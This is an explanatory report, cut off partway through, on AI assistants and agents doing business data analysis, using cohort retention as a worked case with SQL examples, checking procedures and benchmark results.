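# AI assistants in business data analysis: accuracy, checking and the work of analysts, with cohort retention as a case

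## What AI assistants do in routine business analysis

Business data analysis uses a company's records to answer questions about the business, such as how many orders shipped late, which customers stopped paying, or what share of new users came back. General-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now do part of this work. Someone types a question in ordinary words, and the assistant writes code to compute the answer from the company's data, runs it and replies with a figure. Uber's internal tool alone handles more than 1.2 million such queries a month, according to *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026).

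Business questions usually come from operators, the people who run a product, sales, finance or operations function, and analysts are employed to answer them. Both depend on raw data, the recorded events and transactions behind every reported figure, with a row for each sign-up and each time somebody opened the app. A company normally copies these records into a data warehouse, a central database for analysis, which its analysts query in SQL, the standard language for databases.

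### One request, start to finish

Suppose an operator at a subscription app asks, early in April, what share of January sign-ups came back in February.

The analyst has to define "came back" before touching any data, since it might mean opening the app, using a particular feature, or paying. Anthropic (2026), describing how its own staff get business figures, lists similar questions about "active users": which actions count, whether to include fraudulent accounts, and how far back to look. Say the analyst and the operator agree to count any opening of the app during the calendar month, though other reasonable definitions would give different numbers.

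The people who signed up in January form a cohort, a group of users who started in the same period. The operator wants that cohort's retention rate, the share of it that is active in a given later period:

R(c, k) = (members of cohort c active in period k after joining) / (all members of c)

Here c is January and k is 1, because February comes one month after January. If 1,000 people signed up and 420 of them opened the app in February, the rate is 420 / 1,000, or 42%. Analysts usually compute several cohorts together and lay them out in a table. With invented numbers, at the end of March:

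| Joined in | Members | Month 0 | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | 100% | 42% | 35% |
| February | 1,500 | 100% | 36% | |
| March | 1,200 | 100% | | |

Each row follows one cohort, and its denominator stays the same, so 35% means 350 of the original 1,000 users, regardless of February's activity. Datadog's *Retention*, the manual page for a commercial retention chart, interprets its grid the same way. Datadog summarizes a column by weighting each cohort by its size, which here gives 960 returning users out of 2,500, or 38.4%, for month 1. The table is triangular because newer cohorts have blanks in the later columns, where, as Mixpanel's *Cohort analysis in 2026* explains, those months have not happened yet.

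Then the analyst has to find the right tables, which can take longer than any other step. OpenAI keeps about 70,000 datasets, and *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) quotes an employee who spends hours telling similar tables apart: "Some include logged-out users, some don't." Once the analyst has the right two tables, here called `signups` and `app_opens`, the query is short.

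```sql
SELECT 1.0 * COUNT(DISTINCT o.user_id)
           / COUNT(DISTINCT s.user_id) AS retention
FROM signups s
LEFT JOIN app_opens o
  ON  o.user_id = s.user_id
  AND o.opened_at >= '2026-02-01'
  AND o.opened_at <  '2026-03-01'
WHERE s.signed_up_at >= '2026-01-01'
  AND s.signed_up_at <  '2026-02-01';
```

The database pairs each January sign-up with any February openings by the same user, counts the distinct users on each side and divides the February count by the January count. The word LEFT in the query keeps the people who never returned. Without it, the database leaves them out of both counts, so the result is 100%, with no error message.

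Nobody would believe a retention rate of 100%, but many faults produce believable numbers, so the analyst checks the result. The analyst checks whether the count of 1,000 matches the sign-up total that finance already uses, whether 42% is close to the figure for December's cohort, and whether ten users picked at random have the history that the query implies. Xu and colleagues name joins that match many rows to many rows and unhandled nulls (empty cells) as two common faults that can silently spoil a result. The analyst then reports the number, the definition behind it and anything the operator should know before acting on it.

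*The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) cites an earlier interview study that split the work of enterprise analysts into discovery, wrangling, profiling, modeling and reporting. The January question needs no modeling, and writing the SQL is a small part of the other four tasks.

### The same request, given to an agent

The simplest assistants write a query and leave a person to run it and judge the result. An agent repeatedly runs code or queries, reads the results and decides its next step. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) grades these systems by autonomy on a scale modeled on the one for self-driving cars, from L0, where people do everything, to L5, where the software is fully autonomous. An assistant that only replies to prompts is at L1. At L2, the software can query a database and respond to the results, within a workflow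 that people have designed. At L3, it plans the workflow itself while a person supervises. Zhu and colleagues see the field moving from L2 to L3.

AI assistants analyze data by exchanging text with a computer that runs their code. Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the documentation for running code with Claude, describes the model writing a command that runs on an isolated computer without internet access. The model gets back whatever the program printed, any error messages, and a return code, which is 0 if the program finished without failing. It then writes another command or answers the question. According to OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT handles uploaded spreadsheets in much the same way, writing Python code and running it in a notebook. To let an assistant answer questions from a data warehouse, a company gives it a database connection.

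To answer the January question, an agent might list the tables, look at a few rows of the likely ones, run a query, get 100%, and go back to fix the join. Xu and colleagues describe similar behavior in OpenAI's internal agent, which looks for the cause and tries again when an intermediate result looks wrong, such as a query that returns zero rows. Ma and colleagues counted the steps agents took on 104 questions, which were harder than the January question because each drew on at least two databases. The three agents they tested averaged between 16 and 30 model calls and about 10 database queries per question. GPT-5.5 typically wrote one large program, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the work into many small commands.

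Settling the definition changes the answer more than any other step. OpenAI's agent asks for clarification when a request is unclear, but if nobody replies it uses a default, so it may answer a question about business growth that gives no dates with data from the last seven or 30 days. It lists its assumptions beside the answer and links to the underlying results, but an operator has to read the list to catch a bad default. Anthropic's agent follows written instructions that copy a senior analyst's routine: clarify the question, find sources, run the query, then pass the result to other agents to challenge it. The instructions include ready-made patterns for common requests, such as retention curves.

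### Computing a number and stating one

A language model can also produce a figure without code. Given a table as text, it generates the digits of an answer the way it generates any other text. *PAL* (2022) proposed instead that the model write a program and a Python interpreter do the calculation.

Later tests support the idea. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models, mostly from 2025, on adding two random numbers, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Without code, every model's accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Many of the mistakes were basic, such as missed carries or misaligned columns. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution did much better because it usually ran a short script, and it erred only when it skipped the script or miscopied the output.

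Business totals rarely run to 20 digits, so counting across many rows is closer to routine analysis. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested models on classifying and counting items scattered through long texts. Most scored below 50% once the input reached 128,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. A log of app openings by a few thousand users would easily exceed that length.

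Running code can be more accurate than reading a table as text when tables are long, but less accurate when they are short. *TableRoute* (Wang, Gan and Qi, 2026) compared always reading the text with always running code. On a set of mostly short tables, reading gave 75.2% correct answers and code 64.6%. On mostly long tables, reading gave 41.0% and code 59.5%. These figures are averages across Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini, which are old by now, and current models would probably score higher with both methods. But company tables are long, and many do not fit into a model's input, so reading is often not an option. *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a Python tool even for tables of 1,000 rows. It cited findings from 2024 that models working from text alone are unreliable at looking up a single cell.

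Running code handles the arithmetic, but it doesn't correct mistakes in translating the question into a program. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that "an interpreter faithfully executes a wrong program". For example, if `app_opens` in the earlier retention query also recorded background refreshes, which phones trigger on their own, the query would still run with return code 0, but it would report 58% retention instead of 42%. The SQL would have no faulty lines and the figure would be exact, but it would answer a different question, namely what share of January's users still had the app on their phones.

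Modern models rarely write SQL that fails outright (Zhuang, 2026, *ErrorLLM*), so error messages offer limited protection. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) describes the remaining faults, in which a query runs but returns something other than what the user wanted, for instance because the model confused two columns with similar names. Self-correction did not fix these faults.

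Wang and colleagues read through 600 failures and attributed the largest share, 42%, to matching the question to the wrong column, value or operation. On the biggest tables, where the systems had to use code, that share was 52%. In Ma and colleagues' study, by contrast, only about one in ten wrong answers came from using the wrong data. About nine in ten came from a bad plan or a faulty implementation, such as averaging each book's average rating when the question called for the average of all the ratings. However, their agents had few tables to choose from, since all but one of the 17 datasets held 27 or fewer. At Anthropic, where one concept may have hundreds of plausible fields, the data team considers finding the right one the central problem and writing the SQL afterwards trivial. A company with a large warehouse can expect its errors to be more like Anthropic's than like those Ma and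 colleagues found.

### Why a figure is harder to check than a program

A developer can test AI-written code with small programs that feed in known inputs and compare the output with the specification. If a login page must reject wrong passwords, for example, a test tries one. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents bring the greatest efficiency gains where such checks run automatically, and it ranks software development first. Anthropic contrasts coding, where many solutions are possible and tests serve as guardrails, with business data, where a question often has one correct answer from one correct source and there is no automatic way to prove that a given figure is correct.

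Analysts can also write some tests, such as checks that no retention rate exceeds 100% or that the January cohort is the same size today as yesterday. The background-refresh error passes both. To catch it, someone must already have the right answer or know `app_opens` well enough to be suspicious. OpenAI tests its agent against right answers. Xu and colleagues describe a set of important questions, each with a query that a person wrote, and a grader that compares the agent's query and results with that person's. This works for questions that someone has already answered, but for a new question, a person would first have to do the work that the agent was meant to save.

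Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, take the argument further for scientific data. A coding agent gets closer to a correct program because each failed test rules out a wrong one, but they argue that an agent that keeps reanalyzing a fixed dataset mostly accumulates defensible results. They gave two agents the same US health survey and told them to find opposite results. One found a small, statistically significant link between higher vitamin D and fewer depressive symptoms, and the other found no link, both by methods an epidemiologist could defend. Because the agents were told what to find, the exercise doesn't measure how often agents go wrong without such prompts, but it does show how much the choice of defensible methods can change the result.

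Once cohort retention is defined, the raw data determines the number. If one analyst gets 42%, a second analyst working independently should get exactly 42% too, but this check repeats most of the original work.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Several kinds of evidence about these systems are available, and each covers something different. A worked case, in which someone recomputes a single figure from raw data, shows how an error arises but not how often. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers, give accuracy rates and allow comparisons between models. They tend to leave out open-ended requests such as "why are my sales going down?", and Ma and colleagues caution that accuracy on their benchmark does not mean a system is ready for deployment. Error audits, in which people or other models review individual wrong answers, reveal causes. Company reports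 cover daily use on real data warehouses, but the companies measure their own results, often with their own test questions, and Anthropic concedes that such tests do not show a team how the live agent performs. The most direct evidence on time saved comes from experiments that compare people working with and without AI, provided that the time spent checking the output is counted. Economic theory can show when delegation is worthwhile for a given error rate and cost of checking, but both numbers have to come from other sources. Surveys and employment data are the main sources on jobs. They track what analysts and operators do and how many of them companies employ, but these figures also change with interest rates and hiring cycles.

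## How a retention table goes wrong and how to check it

An invented example shows how ordinary faults change a retention rate. A company's `accounts` table lists 1,000 accounts created in January. Engineers opened 100 of them for testing, and a script uses those every month. The other 900 belong to customers, 360 of whom used the app in February. The company wants to know what share of customers come back, so the correct rate is 360 / 900, or 40%.

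A second table, `monthly_activity`, has one row for each combination of account, month and device. This query counts the January customers and those who returned:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT a.account_id) AS cohort,
       COUNT(DISTINCT m.account_id) AS returned
FROM accounts a
LEFT JOIN monthly_activity m
  ON  m.account_id = a.account_id
  AND m.month = '2026-02-01'
WHERE a.created_at >= '2026-01-01'
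  AND a.created_at <  '2026-02-01'
  AND a.is_test = FALSE;
```

It returns 900 and 360.

### Believable wrong figures

Without its last condition, the query also counts the 100 test accounts, all of which were active. It returns 1,000 and 460, so retention comes out at 46%. This error grows as customers leave. If only 45 of the 900 customers still used the app a year later, the true rate would be 5%, but the table would show 145 / 1,000, or 14.5%. The rate in the table could never fall below 10% while the test accounts stayed active.

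The join can also go wrong. In February, 180 of the 360 returning customers used both a phone and a laptop, so they have two rows each, and the 360 people account for 540 rows. Someone who believes that the table has one row per account might leave out a DISTINCT:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT a.account_id) AS cohort,
       COUNT(m.account_id)          AS returned  -- rows, not people
```

With the rest of the query unchanged, the counts are 900 and 540, which gives a rate of 540 / 900, or 60%. If DISTINCT is missing from both counts, the rate is 540 / 1,080, or 50%, because the join produces 540 rows of activity plus one row for each of the 540 customers who did not return.

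Both models and people make this mistake. *GROUND* (2026), which tests a system of approved metric definitions, describes a model that counted the individual lines on a car dealer's monthly repair orders instead of the orders. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) audits the reference queries people wrote for two public sets of database questions. In four of the 121 queries checked from one set, a join or similar operation multiplied the rows and the query did not remove the duplicates. In the other set, the writers left DISTINCT out of five counts, so an AI system that correctly included it lost marks.

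Deleted records are harder to notice because the query is correct. Suppose 150 of the January customers who never came back ask the company to erase their data, and the company removes them from `accounts` in May. The query gave 360 / 900, or 40%, in March. In June it gives 360 / 750, or 48%, although neither the code nor the number of customers who came back in February has changed.

These faults all raise the rate, but others lower it. Jin and Zhu found four reference queries whose date range ended at 00:00 on the final day, which dropped nearly all of that day's records. In a retention query, the same mistake would miss customers whose only February visit was on the 28th.

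### One set of users, several definitions

Even a correct query on clean data gives different rates under different definitions of retention. Google's *[GA4] Cohort exploration*, the help page for cohort tables in Google Analytics, gives an example of three users over five weeks. User A buys only in week 5, user B buys every week, and user C buys only in weeks 1 and 2. Google's standard calculation counts users who bought in the given week, which in week 5 means A and B. The rolling calculation counts only B, who bought in that week and every week before it. The cumulative calculation counts all three, because each had bought in at least one week so far. Adobe's *Retention analysis*, the manual page for a competing product, also describes an "on or after" count, which includes anyone who returns in the given period or later.

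| Definition | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Rolling | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Cumulative | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| On or after | 3/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Week-5 retention can therefore be 33%, 67% or 100%. The old figures in the "on or after" row also change. At the end of week 4, user A had bought nothing, so the week-1 figure was 2/3. User A's purchase in week 5 raised it to 3/3.

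Naming a retention definition does not always make clear which calculation is meant. Treasure AI's *Rolling Retention Done Right in SQL* uses "rolling retention" for what Google calls standard, so an assistant asked for rolling retention could reasonably answer 2/3 or 1/3 for week 5. Charts from the venture capital firm a16z, which published *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect*, count users as retained if they "come back in any later month, even after a gap". That wording fits both the standard and the "on or after" calculation. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when teams in a company use different definitions, agents without a catalog of them can silently mix denominators.

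The company also has to decide what counts as one user. Google builds these cohorts from device data and ignores log-in IDs, so a customer who joins on a laptop and returns only on a phone would look like one lost user and one new user. Datadog lets analysts choose between a user ID, which can reset when someone clears cookies or switches devices, and an account ID, which lasts longer.

### Months, unfinished periods and averages

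A month in a retention table can be a calendar month or a 30-day window. With calendar months, a customer who joins on January 31 and opens the app on February 1 counts as retained in month 1 after a single day. With 30-day windows, the same customer's month 1 runs from March 2 to March 31, while month 1 for a customer who joined on January 1 runs from January 31 to March 1. Days can also be defined in two ways. If a user starts at 11:55 p.m. and returns at 12:05 a.m., Google counts a return on day 1 because its days run from midnight to midnight, but Adobe does not because it requires a full 24 hours to pass.

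A retention table understates retention in recent cohorts when it includes unfinished periods. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, studied 2,635 users of Scout, an AI tool that searches patient records at Duke University's hospitals. Their data ended on August 6. They excluded from the month-1 rate the 160 people who first used Scout in August and the 1,722 who started in July, because the July group had had only six days of August in which to return. Of the remaining 753 users, 450 (59.8%) came back the following month. Including the July group would have more than tripled the denominator.

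Excluding unfinished periods creates a smaller problem, because each column then covers a different group. In the Duke data, retention falls from 59.8% in month 1 to 54.3% in month 2, a drop of 5.5 points. But the month-1 figure includes 92 people who started in June, 75% of whom returned, and the month-2 figure excludes them. Without them, month-1 retention is 381 / 661, or 57.6%, so retention among the same people fell by only 3.3 points. Yeh and colleagues caution that their later figures do not follow a fixed population.

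Averages across cohorts can be misleading too. If one cohort has 900 members and 40% retention, and another has 100 members and 80% retention, the average of the two rates is 60%. But only 440 of the 1,000 people came back, so the average weighted by cohort size is 44%. An operator who asks what share of users return needs the weighted average.

Published figures sometimes show signs of such a mixture. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports an average retention rate of 44.79% on day 1, but only 36.6% of the service's 10,696 users ever came back after their first day. Within one group of users, the day-1 rate can't exceed the share who ever came back. The two figures must come from different groups or different averaging methods. Giving small daily cohorts the same weight as large ones could produce the gap.

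### Noise in cohort tables

The 40% in the invented example is an exact fact about 900 customers. It becomes uncertain when somebody uses it to judge whether a later cohort is better or worse, because each customer's return depends partly on chance. The usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the retention rate and n is the number of people in the cohort. At 40% retention, the margin is 9.6 percentage points for a cohort of 100 and 3.2 points for a cohort of 900. Even if nothing about the product or its customers changes, about 19 in 20 cohorts of 100 will land between roughly 30% and 50%. When comparing two cohorts of equal size, the margin is wider by a factor of √2, so two cohorts of 900 should differ by about 4.5 points before anyone looks for a cause.

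Real cohorts are often small. The June cohort at Duke, with 92 people and 75% retention, has a margin of error of about 9 points. Amplitude's *Cohort Analysis*, a guide from a company that sells these charts, warns that 40% retention in a cohort of 30 is noise. The margin of error for that cohort is 17.5 points.

A table also has many cells, and about one in 20 will fall outside its margin by luck alone. Kohavi (2023), a specialist in online experiments, illustrated this in *Cohort Analysis* by simulating a table with 1,000 sign-ups a week and the same 6% chance of leaving in every cell. His first random draw seemed to contain a very good cohort, a disastrous week around the Fourth of July, and a diagonal of high losses, as if something had gone wrong in one calendar week. More patterns appeared when he converted the losses into retention rates, because a cohort that loses a few extra people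 early on looks worse in the columns that follow.

Kohavi also objects to the retention curves that companies draw by averaging each column. The last points average very few cohorts, only two at week 10 in a chart he criticizes, and those cohorts are the oldest. If a product doubles its retention halfway through the year, the improvement affects only some of the averages, and the curve can still slope down. Even when a drop is real, analysts can't identify its cause from the drop alone, since the company might have released 15 features in those weeks. He recommends A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. He adds that retention is very hard to change. At Microsoft's search engine Bing, only one of about 5,000 experiments improved sessions per user, a related measure.

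His argument is strongest for small differences. He notes that detecting a 5% relative change in a 5% conversion rate takes more than 100,000 users in each group. Retention of 40% takes far fewer. A common approximation for the number needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where d is the difference to detect. A 5% relative change, from 40% to 42%, requires about 9,600 people per cohort, while a change of 10 points requires about 400. A company with cohorts of 900 can therefore expect to see a 10-point drop in its table, but it should ignore a 2-point one.

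Large changes do occur, and an overall average can hide them. Amplitude gives the example of a company whose overall retention is 10% because its January cohort retains 20% of users and its March cohort 3%. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports a real decline in retention among the volunteers who write notes to correct or explain posts on X. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still contributing a year later. The figure was 34% for people who started in the first half of 2024 and 31% for those who started in the second half. Even if each cohort had only 900 people, the nine-point fall would be twice the margin of error for the difference between two cohorts. An A/B test could not have measured this decline, because nobody can randomly assign people to join in 2023 or 2024.

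### Checking a figure against raw data

A reader who sees only the finished table has no way to tell the correct 40% from the faulty 46%, 48% or 60%. An analyst with access to the underlying records can extend the quick checks described earlier into a fuller procedure:

1. Recount the cohort in the original sign-up log, with test accounts and customers separate.
2. Count the rows before and after each join.
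3. Trace about ten users by hand in the log of app events.
4. Compare the counts with a trusted total, such as finance's.
5. Test invariants, the rules that the figures must obey under the chosen definition.

For the invented company, the checks would find these errors:

| Check | Test accounts left in (46%) | Rows counted as people (60%) | Customers deleted (48%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recount the cohort | Yes, 1,000 against 900 | No | Yes, 750 against 900 |
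| Compare row counts | No | Yes, 900 becomes 1,080 | No |
| Trace ten users | Usually | Almost always | Only with users from the sign-up log |
| Compare with finance | Yes, 1,000 against 900 | No | Yes, 750 against 900 |
| Test invariants | No | No | Only with an earlier cohort size on file |

The recount has to start from the sign-up log because the `accounts` table no longer includes deleted customers. A recount from `accounts` would give 750 again and so fail to reveal the error.

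To check the row counts, the analyst needs to know what the join should do. A LEFT JOIN to a table with at most one matching row per customer leaves 900 rows at 900, so a rise to 1,080 means duplicates. Without LEFT, the join drops customers with no activity, and only the 540 activity rows remain. It is safer to count distinct customers as well, because these two faults can cancel out. If returning customers had 2.5 rows each on average, a join without LEFT would produce exactly 900 rows.

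When an analyst traces users by hand, the choice of users affects which errors turn up. Test accounts make up 10% of the January accounts but 22% of those in the faulty count of returning users. Ten random picks from all 1,000 accounts would include a test account about 65% of the time, and ten from the 460 "returning" accounts about 91% of the time. Deleted customers never appear in a sample from `accounts`, but ten picks from the 900 customers in the sign-up log would include at least one about 84% of the time. Tracing is also the best way to find an event that does not mean what its name suggests, as in the earlier `app_opens` example, where background refreshes were counted as openings. All the counts there could agree, and only a user's history would show "openings" at four every morning.

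Totals rarely match a trusted source exactly, so the analyst has to find out where the difference lies. Yeh and colleagues compared their 2,635 users with a separate export that contained 2,534. The gap is 101 people, or 4% overall, but it is 11% among users from before Scout's hospital-wide launch on July 9. That period includes 96 of the 101 people and all 753 people behind the month-1 retention rate. Yeh and colleagues attribute the gap to exports made at different stages for different purposes, and they treat the larger set as the standard.

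A retention table can differ from an activity report without either being wrong. ThinkingAI's *Retention Analysis Data Verification*, a help page for another analytics product, explains that a retention report counts only people in the starting cohort, while an activity report counts everybody. The invented company's total of active users in February would include customers who joined in December, so the analyst must restrict that total to customers who joined in January before comparing it with the retention table.

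The checks that apply to a retention table depend on how retention is defined. For a single fixed cohort, rolling retention cannot rise from one period to the next, because a user who misses a period is not counted again, and cumulative retention cannot fall. These limits do not always hold in a pooled table, where rolling retention can rise when a weak cohort is too recent to appear in the later columns. Standard retention can rise or fall even for a single cohort, so a rise from 35% to 38% does not prove an error. Counting rows instead of customers would push the rate above 100% only if returning customers averaged more than 2.5 rows each.

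An agent with database access can run most of these counts itself, which is different from asking it whether its answer is right. KDnuggets' *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets* gave GPT-5.6 Terra its own answers and told it to verify everything because executives would see the numbers. In one case the model corrected a row count but approved a backwards conclusion. In another it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

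### Tests of assistants on retention

No published test appears to have had assistants build retention or churn tables and scored those tables separately against raw data. In *Evals for Data Agents*, a note on the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, Husain (2026) says that good benchmarks are scarce for questions such as which cohort had the highest churn.

Several tests partly cover retention analysis. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) gives agents long series of requests, some of which involve retention. An agent might have to compare retention across regions for one group of users, then return to the original group with a revised retention metric. This tests whether the agent keeps track of changing definitions, but retention is only one step in a longer analysis.

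*Generating Expressive and Customizable Evals for Timeseries Data Analysis Agents with AgentFuel* (Maddi, Naval and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial and open-source agents on data closer to a retention table, including simulated records of what shoppers did on a website. The agents reached 73% accuracy on simple totals and averages, but only around 10% on questions that depended on the order or timing of events, or on an unusual incident. One of these questions was how long users typically take to add a product to their cart after viewing it. Retention also depends on the order of events, since a user must join before they can return, but a monthly table needs only two dates per user and is simpler than most of these questions. The agents date from early 2026, and current ones would probably do better. Maddi and colleagues also sorted the questions in three widely used benchmarks and found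 that 92% to 96% of them required no tracking of sequences or incidents, so a high score on those benchmarks is little evidence that an agent can do this kind of work.

*Can Agents Take On Enterprise Analytics?*, by Vivrekar and Newman, reports Amplitude's test of its own agent. The agent succeeded on 80% of questions about what happened and 76% of questions about why, a category that includes why one cohort retains better than another. Each score covers a whole category, and a language model graded the agent using criteria that people had written.

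The most direct evidence is a single case with no reference answer to check the result against. *Testing Claude in Chrome 3* (Rinako, 2026) describes an analysis at the software company Rimo, which wanted to know whether new users who first recorded audio stayed longer than those who first uploaded a file. Claude Opus 4.6 worked directly in the company's data warehouse. It first counted users as retained if they did anything afterwards, and got 97.85% for one group and 100% for the other. An app usually logs several events in a single visit, so nearly everyone counts as retained under that definition. Without being prompted, Claude rejected the definition as useless and instead counted users who returned on a different day.

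The new rates looked reasonable, but Rinako noticed that the data showed only a few hundred uploaders over many months. When she raised this, Claude counted the upload events by month and found that they stopped on the date an event with a different name began. The comparison had missed everyone who uploaded a file after the change. With the new event name, retention in the two groups was nearly identical. The first answer took about 11 minutes and the whole exercise about 30, but nobody recomputed the final rates independently. Rinako trusted them because the number of users now matched what her team expected.

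Claude caught the fault that produced an absurd number, but a person caught the one whose result looked plausible. Counting the cohort month by month at the start would have exposed the renamed event without relying on anyone's intuition.

Changes like this are common in company data but can be missing from benchmarks. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a food delivery company with 235 tables. It leaves out obsolete tables, as well as figures that don't reconcile, so that every question has one clear answer. The three consultants who helped design the data said this omission was the most significant difference between the simulation and their customers' systems.

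## Benchmarks with known answers

When Claude compared two groups of new users at Rimo, nobody had a correct retention rate to check its answer against. Benchmark designers avoid this problem by establishing a reference answer to each question before they test any model.

### How designers build and grade a benchmark

Ma and colleagues built the Data Agent Benchmark at UC Berkeley with the software company Hasura. One of its questions is which English-language books in the category "Literature & Fiction" have a perfect average rating of 5.0. The researchers worked out the answer from a clean public dataset of books and reviews, then damaged the data and gave the agent only the damaged version. They deleted the column that gave each book's language and had GPT-4o work the language into a passage of free text. They also put books and reviews in separate databases and changed the identifiers,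 so that a book called `bid_123` in one is `bref_123` in the other.

Graders vary in strictness. For each question, Ma and colleagues wrote a small script that searches the agent's reply for the right titles, or for a number within a set tolerance. The script passes a reply that contains the complete correct answer, even if it also gives wrong ones. Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard*, which ranks agents on about 450 questions, requires a near-exact match. Other benchmarks use a language model to judge replies.

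Models can answer the same question differently each time, so benchmark designers often run every task several times. They report pass@1 (the share of tasks solved on a single attempt, averaged over the attempts), pass@5 (the share solved on at least one of five attempts) or pass^5 (the share solved on all five). For example, an agent that tries three tasks five times each, and succeeds five, three and zero times, has a pass@1 of 8/15 (53%), a pass@5 of 2/3 (67%) and a pass^5 of 1/3 (33%).

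### Spreadsheet questions, five attempts each

The newest scores, as of December 3, 2026, are on Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, a leaderboard from an independent testing firm. The benchmark has 80 tasks in 14 domains, including trade statistics, financial models and project schedules. For each task, the agent gets a folder of spreadsheets and documents and a computer that runs Python, and must submit only the final value. According to Artificial Analysis, people wrote the reference answers and the firm validated them independently.

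The firm keeps the questions private but describes the source files for two examples, both of which use California's Medicaid expenditure reports. One workbook covers fiscal years 1997 to 2001 and two more cover 2024, so the agent has to navigate reports from periods more than 20 years apart.

| Measure | Leading model | Score | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass^5 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62.5% | 80 tasks |
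| pass@1 | Inkling 2 Small | 71.3% | 400 attempts |
| pass@5 | Inkling 2 Mini | 91.3% | 80 tasks |

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in November on Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines. The model solved 73 of the 80 tasks at least once, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved more of them every time.

If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent of the others, a model with a pass@1 of p would have

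pass^5 = p⁵ and pass@5 = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

If each attempt had an independent 71.3% chance of success, the best pass@1 of any model, pass^5 would be only 18%. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass^5 is 62.5%, more than three times that, although its pass@1 can't exceed 70.5%, the third-highest on the leaderboard. Its successes and failures must therefore cluster by task. It got 50 tasks right on all five attempts, which accounts for 250 correct answers. With a pass@1 of at most 70.5%, it had at most 282 correct answers in total, which leaves no more than 32 for the 150 attempts at the other 30 tasks. It was therefore wrong on at least 118 of those 150 attempts, or about 79%.

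Artificial Analysis' launch article, *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (August 2026), gives all three scores for an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its pass@1 was 64%. If its attempts had been independent, its pass^5 would have been 11% and its pass@5 99%, but the actual figures were 41% and 81%. Slightly more than half of its wrong answers came from the 19% of tasks it never solved, where running it again would not have produced a correct answer. A second run can still reveal a problem by giving a different wrong answer, but the scores don't measure how often that happens.

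In August, Claude Opus 5 led on pass^5 with 54%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 50%. GPT-6.2 Astra beats that Opus 5 score by seven tasks. With only 80 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, though the margin is somewhat smaller for comparisons between models because they all attempt the same tasks. Prices differ far more than scores do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight MiMo-V2.5-Pro both scored 20%, but Sonnet cost $1.34 per task and MiMo cost $0.05.

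### What company documents add

A spreadsheet task comes with its files, but in a company, the rule that decides the answer may be in a memo that the person asking has never read. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such documents matter. Its software, built at Google, simulates a business over weeks or months as customers place orders, engineers change table layouts, and managers issue policies. A hidden log records every operation, and the software uses it to derive questions and the SQL that answers them. The first version, from November 2026, has seven simulated company datasets and 256 tasks.

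| What the model could use | Gemma 4 26B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table and column definitions | 33.3% | 41.9% | 54.6% |
| Definitions and one retrieved document | 42.3% | 56.2% | 71.2% |
| Search tools for tables and documents | 54.6% | 76.6% | 86.6% |
| Raw files and a command line | 47.1% | 77.7% | 88.8% |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the document, which adds between 9 and 17 points. In the last two rows, the models also work as agents, running queries and correcting themselves, so the further gains come from both more documents and more attempts at the problem.

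On questions about a simulated music store, Opus 5.5 answered 15.5% correctly with only the table definitions and 94.0% when it also had the files. The store's revenue figures leave out purchases by test accounts and refunds for orders placed during an outage, and only its policy documents explain this. Similar exclusions changed the retention rate from 46% to 40% in the earlier example.

In a banking task, an agent has to rank districts by "Net Deposit Inflow". The agent must look up the term in the bank's glossary and follow it to a codebook, which defines the term as money in minus money out, excluding loans and interest. A plain SQL condition that excludes the loan and interest codes also drops every row with an empty payment code, including ordinary transfers. The correct query has to keep those rows.

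The simulated documents are more helpful than most real ones. About 93% of them contain fragments of SQL, and 91% of the facts an agent needs come with the exact name of a table, column or code. Few policy memos are written with a database in mind, so accuracy with a real company's documents would probably be lower than 88.8%.

### Questions from a working data warehouse

Brown (2026) built *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark* from 201 questions that employees had asked the internal assistant at ClickHouse, a database company. The assistant handles around 100 messages on a typical weekday. In September 2026, Brown tested 28 models on the questions, using an anonymized reconstruction of the company's data warehouse with 18 tables and 865 columns.

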